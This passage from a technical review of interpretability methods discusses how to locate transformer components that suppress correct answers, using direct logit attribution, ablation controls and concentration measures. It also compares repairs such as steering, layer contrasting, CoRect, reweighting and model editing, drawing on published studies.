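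Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 left the logit difference at −0.535, so the head's behaviour had to change, not just its strength. The transplant is therefore good evidence that what L8H9 learns is enough to reverse the model's preference on many prompts. But the method needs saved checkpoints from training, which most models' developers do not release.

The same study also tested a set of 21 heads in the 160M model that hurt the correct answer at step 2,000 by promoting "John". Replacing their outputs with averages from prompts in which no name repeats raised the logit difference by 0.804. Averaging over many names avoids inserting one particular competing name. The researchers then changed only the value vectors that these heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, substituting those of the other name. The repeated name's logit fell by 2.0 and the substituted name's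 rose by 2.3, so the heads were copying whichever name they read there.

These results concern the choice between two names. At step 2,000, the model's top token was neither name on 98.7% of prompts, so correcting which name it ranked higher would rarely have made it output "Mary".

### Why ranking components one at a time can fail

van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, report that direct logit attribution failed to find the components their model needed, but they use the name for a different procedure. They studied a transformer that takes numerical data and writes a formula to fit it. To find the components needed for writing "sin", they replaced each component with its average output and measured the change in the logit. This is a single-component ablation, so it measures a total effect rather than a direct one.

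They then replaced every component with its average and restored them one by one, starting with those that had the largest individual effects. Restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the model wrote "sin" reliably only once nearly all of them were restored. But a search that evaluated whole sets of components found 57 that were enough.

A likely reason is that components depend on each other. If head A supplies information to head B, restoring B has no effect while A is still missing. The result is a reason for caution about ranking components by single ablations. It has little bearing on DLA as defined here, because the components were in the model's encoder, whose output reaches the answer only through a separate decoder. They therefore made no direct contribution to the logits for DLA to measure.

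DLA can still supply the shortlist for a joint search. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) varied how often two symbols appeared in a prompt and measured how this shifted Pythia-410M's preference between two answer words. They used DLA to choose 192 of the 384 heads, narrowed these to 48 by intervening on one head at a time, and then built sets of up to 12 by testing each new head together with those already chosen. Ablating the final sets removed 66–92% of the shift.

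They scored each set on both removal and replacement, because the two tests can give different results. Ablating a set may remove the shift only because it disrupts the model. Replacing the set's outputs with averages from prompts with the opposite count should move the preference in a predictable direction, which disruption alone is unlikely to do. The equivalent test for a suspected suppressor would be to take its output on a prompt the model gets wrong, insert it into a similar prompt the model gets right, and check whether the preference for the correct answer weakens.

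### Controls

On a set of prompts that the model always gets wrong, accuracy starts at 0%, so any disturbance can only raise it. If ablating a suspect fixes some of the errors, that is therefore weak evidence unless ablating random components fixes fewer. The random components should be of the same type and from the same layers as the suspect, because some layers are much more sensitive than others. Li and colleagues used this control when they tested eight of their heads on a new task, in which the model had to judge which of two states had more reports supporting it. Ablating those heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, while ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8.

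A stricter control uses random heads that also behave like the suspected ones. Dahiya and Blondin compared their 21 harmful heads with 200 sets of heads from the same layers that had similar attention and output sizes. Replacing the harmful heads raised the logit difference by 1.09, while replacing any of the other sets raised it by no more than 0.06. The result was much less clear in a second 160M model that they trained separately, where replacing the chosen heads raised the logit difference by 0.319 and replacing the other sets raised it by up to 0.316.

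Researchers should also measure the effect on prompts they did not use to choose the suspects. The highest of several hundred noisy scores is probably too high, and a second set of prompts corrects for this. New names and sentence templates make the test stronger, since a head may respond to a particular phrasing.

The next control is to ablate the suspect on prompts the model already answers correctly. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, studied a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B that too often classified ordinary words such as "tablet" as jargon. They learned new weights for the components' direct contributions, and these weights almost eliminated the contributions of one head and one MLP that favoured the answer "jargon". This corrected 270 false alarms but caused the model to miss 146 real jargon terms. The same two components were among the best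 at choosing the right definition of a medical term, so removing them could also hurt performance on that task.

Whole MLPs especially need testing on other tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the heads and MLPs that mattered most for each of six tasks in five models. Ablating a task's own components reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 or 5.4 points more than ablating another task's components, depending on how they were chosen. The sets of components for different tasks overlapped heavily, mostly because they shared MLPs.

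Measuring general language-modelling loss is the broadest check, and it can show that a suspect is useful elsewhere, as it did for the copy-suppressing head L10H7. But an unchanged or improved loss does not rule out damage to a specific ability. Pythia-160M's loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, even though the model went through a phase of ranking "John" above "Mary" during that period.

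## Is the suppression in a few components or many, and where should one intervene?

Once tests confirm that certain components suppress the correct answer, the choice of repair depends on how the suppression is divided among them. The suppression is sparse if a few heads or neurons account for most of it. It is dense if most of it comes from many neurons in one sublayer, usually an MLP. It is distributed if many components, often in several layers, each contribute a small share.

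Researchers use words like "sparse" inconsistently. Keng and Sun, for example, call a pattern "sparse" when the high-scoring components are thinly scattered, and conclude that the ability is more spread out. Reporting numbers alongside the label is therefore safer.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the share of the total negative contribution that comes from the k most negative components. The negative terms in the worked example are −1.6, −1.1, −0.2 and −0.1, which add up to −3.0. Head 3 accounts for 53% of this total, and head 3 and the MLP together account for 90%.

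The effective number of components needs no choice of k:

effective number = (sum of magnitudes)² ÷ (sum of squares)

The effective number of components equals 1 if one component accounts for all the suppression and n if n components contribute equally. In the worked example it is 9 ÷ 3.82, or about 2.4. Thirty components that contribute −0.1 each also add up to −3.0, but their effective number is 9 ÷ 0.3 = 30.

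The Gini coefficient is 0 when all components contribute equally and approaches 1 when one component contributes everything. It depends heavily on which components are listed. For the four negative terms above it is 0.45, but adding 96 components that contribute nothing raises it to 0.98. Thirty equal contributions have a Gini of 0, which rises to 0.97 if the list also includes 970 components that contribute nothing. A high Gini can therefore occur with either two suppressors or thirty. The effective number doesn't change when components that contribute nothing are added.

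Many tiny scores can distort both the share and the effective number. Suppose the model in the worked example also has 500 components that contribute −0.01 each and 500 that contribute +0.01 each. These cancel out in the logit difference, but they add 5.0 to the total negative contribution. The combined share of head 3 and the MLP falls from 90% to 34%, and the effective number rises from 2.4 to about 17. Subtracting the scores on matched prompts that the model gets right removes much of this background of small scores.

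The components responsible may also differ between prompts. Suppose a model makes ten errors, and in each one a different head contributes −2. Every error has an effective number of 1. But if researchers average the scores over the ten prompts, each head has −0.2 and the effective number is 10, so ten sparse errors look like one distributed error. Researchers should therefore calculate the effective number separately for each prompt and report it with the overlap between the prompts' lists of top suppressors.

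Counting an MLP as a single component has the opposite effect, making suppression look sparse when it is spread across many neurons. If an MLP's contribution of −1.1 comes from 1,100 neurons that contribute −0.001 each, the effective number is 1 when counting sublayers and 1,100 when counting neurons, and no single neuron is worth removing.

### Thirty-five components that forbid a word

In one well-studied case, the model suppresses the correct answer because it was instructed to. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, told Llama-2 chat models to complete factual statements truthfully but never use a particular word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the forbidden word might be "California" or, for comparison, "Florida". Forbidding the correct answer lowered its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

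They split the final residual stream of the 7B model into 1,057 terms: the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs. Starting from a run whose prompt forbade a wrong answer, they replaced one term with its value from a run whose prompt forbade the correct answer, and measured the change in the correct answer's log-odds. The other terms stayed fixed, so this measures a direct effect, much like DLA but with the normalisation recomputed. Replacing the 35 highest-ranked terms together (28 heads and 7 MLPs) suppressed the answer as strongly as replacing all 1,057. This took 36 terms in the 13B model and 34 in the 70B model, which has about five times as many components as the 7B model.

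The 35 components are an incomplete list of suppressors. Together they match the net effect of all the components, including some that promote the answer, so suppressors outside the 35 presumably offset those. The count also comes only from prompts on which forbidding the answer cut its odds at least a hundredfold, so it may not apply to weaker suppression. The 35 include 22% of the model's MLPs but only 3% of its heads, and each of those MLPs has 11,008 neurons, so the suppression could still be dense inside them.

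Even a few components can work through different mechanisms. The top-ranked head gives 57.1% of its attention to the forbidden word, while another head among the top twelve gives it 0.04%. The components' combined effect was also larger than the sum of their separate effects. Compensation can't explain this, because later components could not change in response. The cause must be the normalisation or the log-odds, which are not linear in the logits of the other tokens.

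*Forbidden Facts* also describes a real error produced with these suppressors. Wang and colleagues forbade the irrelevant word "floor" and described the assistant as "from California". The probability of "California" for the Golden Gate Bridge question fell from 96.3% to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. They then replaced some components' outputs with those from the run without the added phrase.

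| Components restored | Probability of "California" | Share of the lost log-odds recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 0% |
| Top suppressing head | 37.3% | 21% |
| Top three heads | 59.9% | 40% |
| Top three heads and top four MLPs | 94.3% | 91% |

Intervening on one head was enough to make "California" the top answer again, but the full repair depended as much on the MLPs as on the heads. This result is good evidence that a few components caused the error. The intervention is less useful as a repair because it requires a second run without the phrase that caused the error.

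### Many weak heads

Gao and Gao studied prompts that teach a model arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for complaints. They measured how much each component's direct contribution changed when the correct label switched. Half of the change came from 14 heads in Qwen3-4B and 8 in SmolLM3-3B, and 80% came from 46 and 45 heads, respectively. Qwen's late MLPs partly offset the change, by 0.25 against a final total of 1.33 logits.

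The suppression is similarly concentrated in the two studies, though they describe it quite differently. Gao and Gao describe these 46 heads (about 4% of the heads in Qwen3-4B) as a population in which no single head is necessary. *Forbidden Facts* emphasises that about 35 components (about 3% of those in Llama-2 7B) are enough.

So many heads are involved partly because each contributes little. No head in Qwen directly contributed more than 0.2 logits, so a lead of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. Amplifying a few heads can increase the lead, but it did not fully replace the rest. Gao and Gao doubled the output of three heads that copy the matching label, which raised the correct label's lead by 0.40, compared with 0.04 for three random heads. Multiplying the output by eight instead lowered the lead by 0.56. When they disabled 17 similar heads, the lead fell by 0.89, and amplifying the three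 remaining heads fourfold recovered only about half of that. The other heads must therefore supply something that these three lack.

They also found 24 heads that suppress the most recent label in the model's input. The table shows how much the correct label's lead rose when they replaced these heads' outputs with averages.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest suppressing head alone | +0.13 | +0.12 |
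| All 24 suppressing heads | +1.39 | +1.90 |
| 24 random heads from the same layers | +0.22 | +0.12 |

In Llama, 271 of the 288 heads tested individually changed the lead by no more than 0.03, so testing single heads would have missed a group that reduced the lead by almost two logits.

However, removing this group is a poor fix. The heads that copy labels favour recent examples, and the suppressing heads counteract that bias. Without the suppressing heads, Qwen's average lead nearly triples, but the model tends to choose whichever label came last.

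### Could the test have found a dominant head?

Gao reports effects spread much more evenly across heads. For each TruthfulQA question, Gao took the layer where the correct answer entered the logit lens's top ten, zeroed that layer's heads one at a time, and recorded how far the answer's rank fell. The effects were almost equal, with a Gini coefficient below 0.015 in all five models. Gao concludes that no particular head is responsible for the answer's late appearance.

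The test is badly suited to finding suppressors. It measures how much the answer's rank worsens, but removing a suppressor would improve the rank. It also compares heads only within one layer, so it can't detect a few important heads in other layers. Because it removes one head at a time, it could miss a group like the one in Llama, especially if self-repair hides the effect of each removal.

The ablation could still have found a single head that strongly supported the answer, but the results are too even to be convincing evidence that there was none. Gemma-7B has 16 heads per layer, and a Gini of 0.001 means that the average effects of removing them differed by only a fraction of a percent. Heads with different functions write different vectors, so their effects should not be that similar. A large term shared by all the scores could produce this pattern. For example, if every score were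 1,000 places plus a head-specific amount spread evenly between 0 and 30 places, the Gini would be about 0.005, even though the Gini of the head-specific amounts alone would be about 0.33.

In another experiment in the same paper, the effect was less evenly spread across heads. Gao added noise to the input of Pythia-1.4B and restored one head's output at a time. Two heads each undid 45% of the disturbance on average. The model and task were different, but this result is a reason not to assume that the low Gini holds for attention heads in general.

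### Matching the repair to the outcome

Each outcome suggests a different kind of intervention, and each choice can be tested.

| Outcome | Suitable intervention | Results that would show it was the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Scale down or remove the few heads or neurons | The correct answer barely gains, random heads from the same layers do as well, or new errors have different suppressors |
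| Dense | Subtract a direction or a constant vector from one MLP's output | A random vector of the same length does as well, or the edit breaks as many answers as it fixes |
| Distributed | Steer the residual stream, contrast layers when choosing a token, or fine-tune | Removing a few components does as well with less damage, or the effect disappears on new prompts |

In a dense case, one subtraction can replace thousands of changes to neurons. If m is the MLP's output and d is the direction that separates the correct answer from its rival, the edited output is

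m′ = m − α × (d·m ÷ d·d) × d

With α = 1, the MLP no longer directly affects the logit difference, and with α = 0.5 it has half its original effect. The edit also changes the logits of other tokens whose unembedding vectors overlap with d.

This edit requires knowing the correct answer and its rival, which a deployed model's operator usually doesn't. Subtracting a constant vector, as Lv and colleagues did to repair last-layer damping in GPT-2, requires knowing neither. However, if the vector encodes a default answer, such as "1" in the letter-counting task, subtracting it hurts performance on prompts where that answer is correct.

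When the suppression is spread across many components, steering adds one vector to the residual stream and doesn't need to undo each component's effect separately, but this doesn't always work. Agarwal and colleagues' steering worked on sign errors in Llama-3.3-70B but hardly at all in Phi-4, where many layers contributed to the same sign.

### Scaling, steering and contrasting layers

Gao tried 20 ways of scaling activations, such as damping the MLPs, boosting them, or shrinking the late residual stream. None helped much. In a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best one reduced errors from 52 to 50 on 100 questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, multiplying the late stream by 0.9 raised the error rate from 38% to 66%.

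Gao attributes these failures to factual knowledge being spread through the network. But the experiments scaled broad groups of components without first using DLA to identify which ones suppressed the correct answer in particular errors. This method would probably have failed even if only a few components were responsible. The results show that scaling broad groups is a bad repair, but a more precise intervention might still work.

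Two other methods worked better. One contrasts layers by subtracting an early layer's log-probabilities from the final layer's before choosing an answer. In the other, steering, Gao averaged the difference between the model's activations on truthful and untruthful prompts and added it to the residual stream in several layers. The table shows how often each model preferred the true answer on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions.

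| Model | Unmodified | Contrasting layers | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | 27.8% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.0% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.4% | 22.8% | 27.1% |

Gao reports these gains as percentages of low starting scores, so the 25.4% improvement in Qwen is a rise of 5.6 percentage points. The steering results may also be too favourable. Gao built the steering vectors from 256 TruthfulQA pairs and tested them on all 817 of the benchmark's questions, so some questions were probably used for both.

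Gao suggests contrasting layers when more than about 80% of answers appear late, and steering otherwise. This rule is based on three models. Only Qwen was above the threshold, and the advantage of contrasting over steering in Qwen was not statistically significant. In a pilot on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, both methods lowered accuracy.

The gains also do not show that late layers had been suppressing the correct answer. The contrast method almost always chose layer 0 or 1 as its early layer, and its choice was unrelated to the depth at which the correct answer appeared, so it was not undoing a reversal between a middle layer and the last one. The gains more likely come from penalising tokens that already look probable from the input alone.

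The steering results don't establish that the intervention must cover many layers either. Steering three or five layers of Qwen made almost no difference, while steering ten helped. Total steering strength can't explain this, since a coefficient of 2 in ten layers raised accuracy to 23.6%, while a coefficient of 5 in five layers, a larger total, left it at 22.2%. But Gao added layers starting with those where truthful and untruthful activations differed most, and the top five were the model's last five layers. The next five must have been earlier layers, and steering those alone might have been enough.

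### Cancelling the MLPs' opposition

Ma and colleagues' method, CoRect, uses a version of the dense repair that doesn't require knowing the answer. It runs the model once with the full prompt and once with only the instructions, then looks for tokens that the full prompt makes more likely in the logit lens readings of the late layers. It favours tokens that also appear in the prompt and receive attention there, and uses the best candidate as the target.

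CoRect then cancels the part of each MLP's output that points against the target's unembedding vector, using the formula above with that vector in place of d. Setting α above 1 reverses this part instead of just removing it, so these MLPs promote the target.

Ma and colleagues tested CoRect on NQ-Swap, where the passage contains a substituted answer that conflicts with what the model learned in training. The model's answer counts as correct if it matches the passage's. The table compares CoRect with context-aware decoding, which changes only the final logits, by contrasting them with logits from a run without the passage.

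| Model | Unmodified | Context-aware decoding | CoRect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5% | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.7% | 80.1% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.5% | 65.7% | 70.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.3% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

Most of the improvement is therefore possible without locating anything. CoRect's advantage is larger on other tasks. Averaged over six datasets, it beat context-aware decoding by 1.9 to 7.5 points, partly because context-aware decoding sometimes lowered scores. On ordinary Natural Questions, for example, it lowered Mistral's score from 46.3% to 33.5%, while CoRect raised it to 56.3%.

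Outputting the target directly also worked less well than editing the MLPs. In one example, direct output produced "Ciff Richard", while the edited model produced "Cliff Richard". Editing the MLPs leaves the rest of the computation in place, so the model can still override or adjust a poor target.

CoRect's success is weaker evidence about which MLPs cause the errors. Its criterion uses the target's raw logit, so it can flag an MLP that lowers the rival's logit even more than the target's, which helps the target win. Cancelling negative projections also always adds a vector that points towards the target, so CoRect is partly a form of steering. To test whether it works by removing suppression or by steering, one could add the same total amount in layers whose MLPs don't oppose the target. If that worked equally well, the location of the suppression would not matter much.

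### Reweighting is different from ablating

Ablating a component changes the input to everything after it. *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* introduced an alternative that changes only the final sum. *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* (2024) gives each head and MLP a weight and learns the weights from labelled examples:

new logits = w₁ × (contribution of component 1) + w₂ × (contribution of component 2) + …

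A penalty on the weights pushes many of them to zero. The rest of the model runs as usual, so no later component can compensate. In the worked example, setting head 3's weight to zero gives a logit difference of exactly +0.9, whereas ablating the head gives 0.0 when the MLP partly compensates. Reweighting therefore suits suppressors that act directly, but it can't correct an error that an early head causes by changing the input to later heads. It also needs labelled examples and a fixed set of possible answers.

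Keng and Sun applied both methods to two tasks about medical jargon. In one, the model chose a term's definition from five options. Zeroing the 20 individually most accurate components reduced its performance to chance, while zeroing random components did much less damage. In the other, the model judged whether a word was jargon, and zeroing the most accurate components did little more harm than zeroing random ones.

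They conclude that the definition task relies on a few specialised components and the jargon task on many. But the two models started at only 58.8% and 53.1% accuracy on the jargon task, where guessing gives 50%. With so little accuracy to lose, the curves would have been shallow even if the task relied on only a few components.

The reweighting results suggest that the harmful computation was more concentrated. Almost eliminating the head and MLP that favoured "jargon" raised the medically trained model's accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1%. So a task can appear to depend on many components while a few of them cause much of the bias. We can't determine how many components suppress the correct answer by measuring which ones support it.

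In the general-purpose version of the model, the same procedure reduced the weights of the same two components less, to 0.39 and 0.27, and accuracy fell from 58.8% to 57.8%. That model didn't have the strong bias towards "jargon", so there was less to correct. A repair that helps one model can lower accuracy in another with the same architecture and nearly the same important components.

### Does localisation show where to edit?

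Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the best place to change a behaviour is the component responsible for it, using 652 facts that GPT-J already knew. They used causal tracing to measure how much each layer's MLP mattered for each fact. The method adds noise to the subject of the prompt, such as "Paris", restores the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns.

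They then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of a single MLP, to replace each fact with a false one. Edits did not work best in the layers that causal tracing identified for that fact, though they should have if localisation were a good guide. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for this method, success was slightly lower for facts with stronger tracing effects there.

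The increase was only 0.1 points partly because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time, by the study's measure, in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation between facts to explain. But when Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and with different goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points. The clearest positive relationship between tracing results and editing success appeared when the editing task used a noisy subject, as causal tracing does.

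The study's suggested explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, and an edit in one layer can override information from others. The study covers only simple facts in two models of up to 6 billion parameters.

The result is weaker evidence against DLA than it may seem, because causal tracing is used to find places that carry a fact, usually at the subject's position, while DLA measures what each component adds to the final prediction. If head 3 contributes −1.6, setting its weight to zero in the final sum must remove that −1.6. DLA therefore identifies a contribution that can be removed, but it doesn't show that head 3's layer is the best place to add a correction. Steering in an earlier layer or retraining another MLP might work better.

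Later studies have found that the relationship between causal tracing and editing success varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that fill in hidden words instead of always writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing and editing success rose and fell together across layers, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream the correlation was 0.33, because edits also worked well in many layers with low tracing scores. Three localisation methods agreed closely in both models, so measurement error is unlikely to explain the difference. The 0.98 doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing predicts the best layer for an individual fact, because a method can identify a layer that is good on average without predicting the best one for each fact.

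Fine-tuning has produced a similar split. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained AI agents on human corrections. One version of the training changed only the layers that causal tests had implicated. In Qwen, this version beat ordinary fine-tuning with all three random seeds and left scores on a small test of general abilities unchanged. It failed in the other model families. Gemma's and Nemo's behaviour collapsed, OLMo-3 lost abilities it should have kept, and Phi-4's results were unstable.

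A successful edit doesn't prove that the location was right. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* argues for judging a location by the best possible intervention there, because a poorly designed edit can fail in the right place. By the same reasoning, edits at other locations should be designed just as carefully. If they work equally well, the first edit's success was not specific to its location.

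Trying a weak version of an intervention may be more informative than measuring where the answer is localised in the network. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) built steering directions for 3,000 questions and added them to a middle layer of a small Qwen model. They tried to predict which directions would shift the model's preference towards the intended answer at higher strengths. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from basic information about the question, method and layer scored 0.66 on a subset of 500 questions. Adding localisation measurements raised the score to 0.68, and adding the model's response to weak steering raised it to 0.80.

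Unsurprisingly, the effect of weak steering predicts the effect of stronger steering, but the test takes little compute, and the localisation measurements were a poor substitute for it. The steering was not very effective. At the better of the two layers, the best type of direction had a clear effect in 13.1% of cases, compared with 9.5% for random directions. Steering also did not reliably correct wrong answers when the model wrote freely.

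### What the repair can cost

An intervention can make a model worse without changing its top answer. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and a late MLP halves the logit difference between them. Before the MLP the preferred answer leads by 2, and afterwards it leads by 1, which gives it a probability of 73%. If the model is right 73% of the time, its confidence is well calibrated. Removing the MLP restores the lead of 2 and raises the confidence to 88%, but the model is still right only 73% of the time, so its average loss rises from 0.58 to 0.67.

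Gao found that multiplying the output of Qwen's final normalisation by 1.2 raised its TruthfulQA score from 21.8% to 24.4% with almost no extra computation. The same change multiplies every logit difference by 1.2 (leaving aside any fixed offsets), so it makes the model more confident in its false answers as well as its true ones. Accuracy does not measure this change in confidence, so a repair should also be judged on calibration and on the loss over ordinary text, where the copy-suppressing head L10H7 was useful.

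CoRect makes models more faithful to the supplied passage, which helps if the passage is reliable. But the "correct" answer on NQ-Swap is often false in the real world, so the same gain would be harmful if the passages contained errors. CoRect is also slower because it needs extra passes through the model.

Steering can also affect related facts. In a test on 100 questions, Jing and colleagues compared a fixed steering strength with a system that predicted the best strength for each question or advised against steering. When the goal was to suppress an answer, the fixed strength clearly damaged related knowledge in 6.0% of cases, compared with 1.8% for the system. Much of that improvement probably came from not steering, which the system advised in 45% of cases.
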